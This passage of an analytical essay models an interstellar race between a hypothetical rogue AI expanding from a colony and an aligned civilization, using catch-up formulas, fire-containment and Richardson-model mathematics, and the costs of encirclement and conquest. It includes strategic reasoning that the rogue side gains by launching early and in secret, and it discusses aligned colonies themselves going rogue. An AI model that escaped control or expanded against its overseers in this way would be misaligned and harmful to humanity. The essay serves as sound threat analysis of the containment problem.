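Suppose a rogue AI starts spreading from the Sun at speed v₁ and the aligned side follows D years later at a higher speed v₂. The rogue AI reaches a distance r after r/v₁ years and the aligned side after D + r/v₂ years. The two are equal at

r = v₁v₂D / (v₂ − v₁)

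Sandberg uses the same condition to decide when it is better to wait for a faster ship. If an aligned side leaves 100 years after a rogue AI and travels at 90% of light speed while the rogue AI travels at 50%, it catches up after about 112 light-years. The sphere that the rogue AI reached first then contains about 24,000 stars. If the speeds are 99% and 90%, the aligned side catches up after 990 light-years, and the sphere contains about 16 million stars, or somewhat fewer because the Milky Way's disc thins out over that distance. If both travel at the same speed, the aligned side never catches up.

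Stops affect when the aligned side overtakes more than where. If both sides make the same hops and 50-year stops, the aligned side still gains 0.89 years per light-year and overtakes after 112 light-years, but this happens nearly 790 years after the rogue AI set out instead of 225. If both sides' ships travel at half light speed and the aligned side needs only 25 years at each stop, it overtakes after 40 light-years, a radius that contains about 1,100 stars.

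An aligned fleet that has to stop and build can't do so at stars the rogue AI already holds. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* describes a related problem for probes that hunt other probes. Pursuers that replicate as often as their prey also have to pause as often, so they don't catch up. Pursuers that replicate less often can catch up, but only in one direction, while the prey spreads in every direction. This matters less to a civilization that can launch from a rich home star in every direction at once. Ships flying from the Sun at 0.9 of light speed without stopping would overtake a rogue front moving at 0.14 of light speed after only 17 light-years, with about 80 stars inside that radius.

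Such ships would have to cross rogue territory, but most of it is empty. On a path of 100 light-years, a ship would on average pass within 0.9 light-years of only one star. At that range, the rogue AI would need a very good telescope to see a coasting ship.

The faster a civilization sends its seeds, the fewer it can land. Sandberg gives formulas for a civilization that can turn mass into energy perfectly and whose ships brake with ideal rockets. Together they imply that the share of its mass it can land at its destination is 1 − v/c. That share is half at 0.5c, a tenth at 0.9c and a hundredth at 0.99c. On a trip of 100 light-years, going from 0.9c to 0.99c therefore saves about ten years but lands nine-tenths fewer seeds.

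Sandberg expects the richer of two equally advanced groups to win any race from the same starting point, because it can send the same probes to the same targets and use its remaining resources to make them faster. The poorer group might reach fewer targets sooner by concentrating on them, but the richer one can copy that if it finds out, so the poorer group has reason to launch early and in secret. A rogue AI that has just lost the Solar System would be in the poorer group's position.

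Sandberg also considers a group with slower ships that settles nearby stars and uses their energy for a faster trip later. In his example, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years to fly there directly, but 214 if it gathered resources first. The gathering has to last between 7 and 40 years, and Sandberg estimates that a civilization needs about 40 years to put a system's resources to use, so the plan would barely work here. It does better over longer distances. The richer group could do the same, and Sandberg calls it a major strategic mistake if it doesn't.

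### The boundary when the rogue AI starts from its colony

In the standard case the two sides start from different stars, ten light-years apart. Suppose both send ships at the same speed v, straight to their targets, and the aligned side's ships leave the Sun τ years before the rogue AI's ships leave the colony. Write a for the distance between the two stars. A distant star in a direction at an angle θ to the line from the Sun to the colony is a·cos θ light-years closer to the colony than to the Sun. The rogue AI gets there first only if a·cos θ is more than vτ. The directions that meet this condition form a cone behind the colony, and its share of the sky is

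½(1 − vτ/a)

If both sides launch at the same time, the boundary is a flat plane halfway between the two stars, and each side gets half. If one side launches earlier, the boundary curves around the late side's star into a hyperboloid that stays open at the far end. The late side keeps a cone of stars forever, unless the early side's ships pass its star before anything leaves it.

How soon the colony can launch depends on how fast it grows. A 1,000-tonne seed that brakes with fusion from half light speed weighs 243,000 tonnes at launch. With a perfect launcher, a colony that doubles yearly could launch one such seed a year by age 27, which is 47 years after the rogue probe left the Solar System. Smaller seeds could leave sooner, but each would need more doublings after landing. With yearly doubling, that extra growth time cancels the head start. The table assumes both sides' ships travel at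 half light speed and counts years from the rogue probe's departure.

| Aligned settlers leave the Sun in year | Their lead over the colony's first ships | Share of the sky where the rogue AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 27 or earlier | 20 years or more | none |
| 30 | 17 years | 7.5% |
| 40 | 7 years | 32.5% |
| 47 | none | 50% |
| 60 | 13 years behind | 82.5% |
| 67 or later | 20 years or more behind | all |

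Each year of delay gives the rogue AI another 2.5 percent of the sky. The aligned side sees the landing in year 30, and if it responds at once, the rogue AI does even worse than in the table. The first aligned ships pass the colony's star in year 50, and by then the colony could have launched only about ten seeds.

The aligned side can respond that fast only if it has grown. If home industry has doubled yearly since the rogue probe left, in year 30 it could send a 1,000-tonne seed to each of the roughly 100,000 stars within 200 light-years using about six months of its output. If it has not grown at all, sending a single seed would take more than 5,000 years of humanity's present energy use. Even if the aligned side reaches a star first, it may not be able to hold it, because the colony could bombard young settlements nearby, much as the aligned side could bombard the colony.

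If one side's front moves faster, it eventually surrounds the other. On the Sun's side of the colony the aligned front moves in straight lines. Past the colony it has to bend around the stars the rogue AI has already taken, and it follows the growing edge of that region until it closes behind it. If both fronts set out together, and ρ is the rogue front's speed divided by the aligned front's, the boundary closes at a distance behind the colony of

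x = (aρ/w) × e^(πρ/2w), where w = √(1 − ρ²)

The table gives the results for the standard distance of ten light-years. The third column shows that the fronts meet much closer in if aligned ships can fly across rogue territory instead of around it. The figures come from geometry, not from a published study.

| How much faster the aligned front is | Closing distance, going around | Closing distance, flying across | Stars enclosed, going around |
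|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 million light-years | 1,000 light-years | does not close inside the Milky Way |
| 10% | 670 light-years | 100 light-years | about 58,000 |
| 15% (ships at 0.9 against 0.5, both with 50-year stops) | 300 light-years | 69 light-years | about 7,400 |
| 56% (equal ships at 0.5, stops of 25 years against 50) | 31 light-years | 18 light-years | about 35 |

If the aligned expansion were one percent faster, it would have to spread farther than the Andromeda galaxy before it encircled the rogue one. Two civilizations near the limits of technology would probably expand at speeds about that close, so in practice neither would surround the other.

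### Fences around a fire

Mathematicians have studied encirclement as a problem about fires. In 2007 Alberto Bressan asked how fast someone has to build a wall to confine a fire that spreads over a plane at speed 1 in every direction. A total building speed above 2 is enough. *A Lower Bound on The Blob* (Schmidt 2026) describes how two walls start from one point and run around the fire in opposite directions, each along its advancing edge, until they meet on the far side. Each wall is a logarithmic spiral built at half the total speed, which has to be faster than the fire spreads. The aligned front closes behind the colony along the same kind of spiral, but it moves at full speed on every side, so any speed advantage over the colony is enough.

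Bianchini and Zizza (2025) proved in *Existence of spiral strategies for blocking fire spreading* that a single builder enclosing a fire with one spiral wall must build more than 2.614 times as fast as the fire spreads.

Nobody knows whether a building speed of 2 or less could ever work. Bressan and Talamini (2026), in *On the Minimum Speed for a Fire Blocking Problem*, rule out speeds up to 1.626, slightly more than the 1.5 that Schmidt had ruled out six weeks earlier. Their basic argument shows that the burned area grows forever if the building speed λ is π/2 (about 1.57) or less. A burned region of area A has an edge at least 2√(πA) long, but by time t the builders have made at most λt of wall, and the fire keeps spreading along the rest of the edge. They reach 1.626 by also using the fact that a finished wall can't move.

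They also prove that a simple closed wall never works at speed 2 or below. Any successful strategy at those speeds would need extra walls that only delay the fire and are eventually surrounded by it. Delaying walls help in a restricted version of the problem. In *Geometric Firefighting in the Half-plane* (2019), builders must complete a straight horizontal wall before the fire gets past it. They need a speed of 2 for a plain wall, but 1.8772 is enough if they add well-placed vertical spurs. The aligned side's equivalent would be outposts that it expects the rogue expansion to flow around, placed where they would delay it most.

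### Firefighters in three dimensions

Near the Sun, an expansion spreads in three dimensions for its first few hundred light-years, because the Milky Way's disc is one or two thousand light-years thick. This is much worse for the defenders than expansion in a plane.

Hartnell's firefighter problem, from 1995, is a simple model of encirclement. A fire starts at some points of a grid. In each step, firefighters permanently protect a fixed number of points, and then the fire spreads to every unprotected neighbor. On a flat grid, two firefighters per step can contain any finite fire. *Fire Containment in Grids of Dimension Three and Higher* (Develin and Hartke, 2004) proves that on a three-dimensional grid, containing a fire that starts at a single point takes five firefighters per step. It also proves that for any fixed number of firefighters per step, there is some finite outbreak they cannot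 contain.

A large front grows by more points in each step than a small one. Develin and Hartke showed that if more than (f − 1)(f − 2)/2 burning points lie on the front in one octant of the grid, the next step adds at least f points to it, so f firefighters can't shrink it. That threshold is 4,851 points for 100 firefighters and about half a million for 1,000, so a force ten times larger can hold back a front about a hundred times larger.

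*The Coarse Geometry of Hartnell's Firefighter Problem on Infinite Graphs* (2015) showed that a fire on a three-dimensional grid can be contained if the number of firefighters per step grows in proportion to time. *The firefighter problem on polynomial and intermediate growth groups* (Amir, Baldasso and Kozma, 2020) proved that the number must grow at least that fast.

A fixed fleet sent to contain an established expansion would therefore probably fail. A rogue front moving at 0.14 of light speed reaches about 18 new stars a year when it is 50 light-years from its origin, and 72 a year at 100 light-years. But if the aligned side settles stars in every direction instead of relying on a fixed fleet, its industry grows roughly with the cube of time, far faster than the theorem requires. The theorem does show that a small outbreak is much easier to contain than a large one.

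Hartnell's firefighters also have some advantages over an interstellar force. They appear immediately wherever they are needed, they know exactly where the fire is, and any point they protect stays protected. An aligned force would reach every new outbreak decades late and might lose the stars it had guarded.

### Two expansions on one grid

The two-type Richardson model comes closer to the rogue case because both sides spread. Each point of a grid is empty or belongs to one of two infections. Each infection spreads to empty neighboring points at random times, at its own average rate. An infected point never switches to the other infection, which amounts to complete defense dominance.

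Deijfen and Häggström's 2007 survey, *The pleasures and pains of studying the two-type Richardson model*, explains that either infection can surround and stop the other through early luck, whatever their rates. Olle Häggström and Robin Pemantle conjectured in the 1990s that both can keep growing forever only if their rates are equal. Within about a decade, mathematicians proved that this is possible at equal rates in any number of dimensions.

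Amir, Elboim and Kozma (2026), in *No coexistence in the two-type Richardson model*, offer a proof of the other half for the plane. In the hardest case to rule out, the slower infection nearly surrounds the faster one and leaves it only a narrow, winding tunnel. They show that if the tunnel stays narrow, random variation in the faster infection's speed is enough for the slower one to eventually close it off. If the tunnel ever becomes wide enough, the faster infection escapes and surrounds the slower one. The proof uses a result from OpenAI that they describe as unverified, but they say that their argument doesn't depend on it and that they had been writing a version without it. The problem remains open in three dimensions, because there the faster infection can have several branches that split and rejoin instead of one tunnel.

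When the rates are equal, they expect each infection to end up with a region shaped roughly like a pizza slice, as the cone behind the colony would look on a plane. Equal rates are probably the more relevant case for two mature civilizations. The result for unequal rates is that one side eventually surrounds the other, but the closing distances above suggest that this could take a long time.

The model also gives a reason to act early. A faster infection that starts late can still lose if the slower one surrounds it while it is small. In the standard case, a rogue expansion moving at 0.14 of light speed passes the Sun 70 years after its first ships leave the colony. An aligned side that hadn't started by then would have to send every ship through territory the rogue AI already held.

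### Ships can jump over a ring

Fires and infections in these models move only to neighboring points, so an unbroken ring stops them. Starships cross empty space, and guards at a star can only stop a probe from settling there. A probe with enough range will fly past the guarded stars and settle farther out.

The ring therefore has to be as thick as the longest jump a rogue probe can make. If the rogue AI holds everything within 50 light-years of its colony, it has about 2,100 stars. The aligned side then needs guards at the next 1,500 stars if the probes can fly 10 light-years, and at about 54,000 if they can fly 100. Nobody knows the probes' range, since it depends on how well shields survive dust and how long a seed keeps working. If the probes were built to cross a galaxy, the aligned side might not be able to complete any ring. Sandberg points out that one side escapes for good if it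 settles galaxies that its rival can never reach because the universe is expanding.

The aligned side has to occupy the places where the rogue AI might land, since it can't really fence the rogue AI in. The strength of the encirclement therefore depends on the strength of those settlements.

### Clearing what the ring encloses

Even a complete encirclement leaves the rogue AI with everything inside it. In *Space races*, Sandberg assumes that scorched-earth tactics make it pointless to take claimed resources by force. If so, whoever settles a star first keeps it permanently, and the rogue AI would keep its region even after being surrounded.

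Even if conquest is possible, it takes far more resources than settling. Suppose the aligned side holds 10,000 stars beyond the ring, and an attacker needs 100 times the defender's resources to win. If each aligned star contributes one percent of its output, together they can overcome one fully armed rogue star. If they attack one star at a time and each campaign takes 50 years, clearing 35 stars takes about 1,750 years and clearing 7,400 takes 370,000. Rogue stars could also help defend each other, and every cleared star would need a garrison against hidden seeds.

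Self-replicating hunters would work slowly and would not eliminate every rogue probe. In Forgan's simulations, predators and prey took 200 to 400 million years to reach a balance across a network of 500 stars when few probes traveled between them. Each new hunter might also go wrong.

The same objection applies to the ring, because every settlement needs an AI able to hold a star without supervision. Hanson's warning about a single failure therefore applies to the aligned side's own colonies. Among 100,000 settlements, even a one in 100,000 chance of each going rogue would probably produce at least one new rogue AI. A nightwatchman on every probe would reduce that risk, if the nightwatchmen can be trusted.

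A civilization might try to prevent this by permanently suppressing everyone else. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), a conference poster, applied game theory to the "deadly probes scenario", in which self-replicating machines spread through a galaxy and destroy young civilizations. To stop new rogue colonies in the same way, the aligned side would need a hunter at every star where a colony could start, ready to act without instructions for as long as anyone might launch a probe. Its own settlement could do that job at any star it had settled first.
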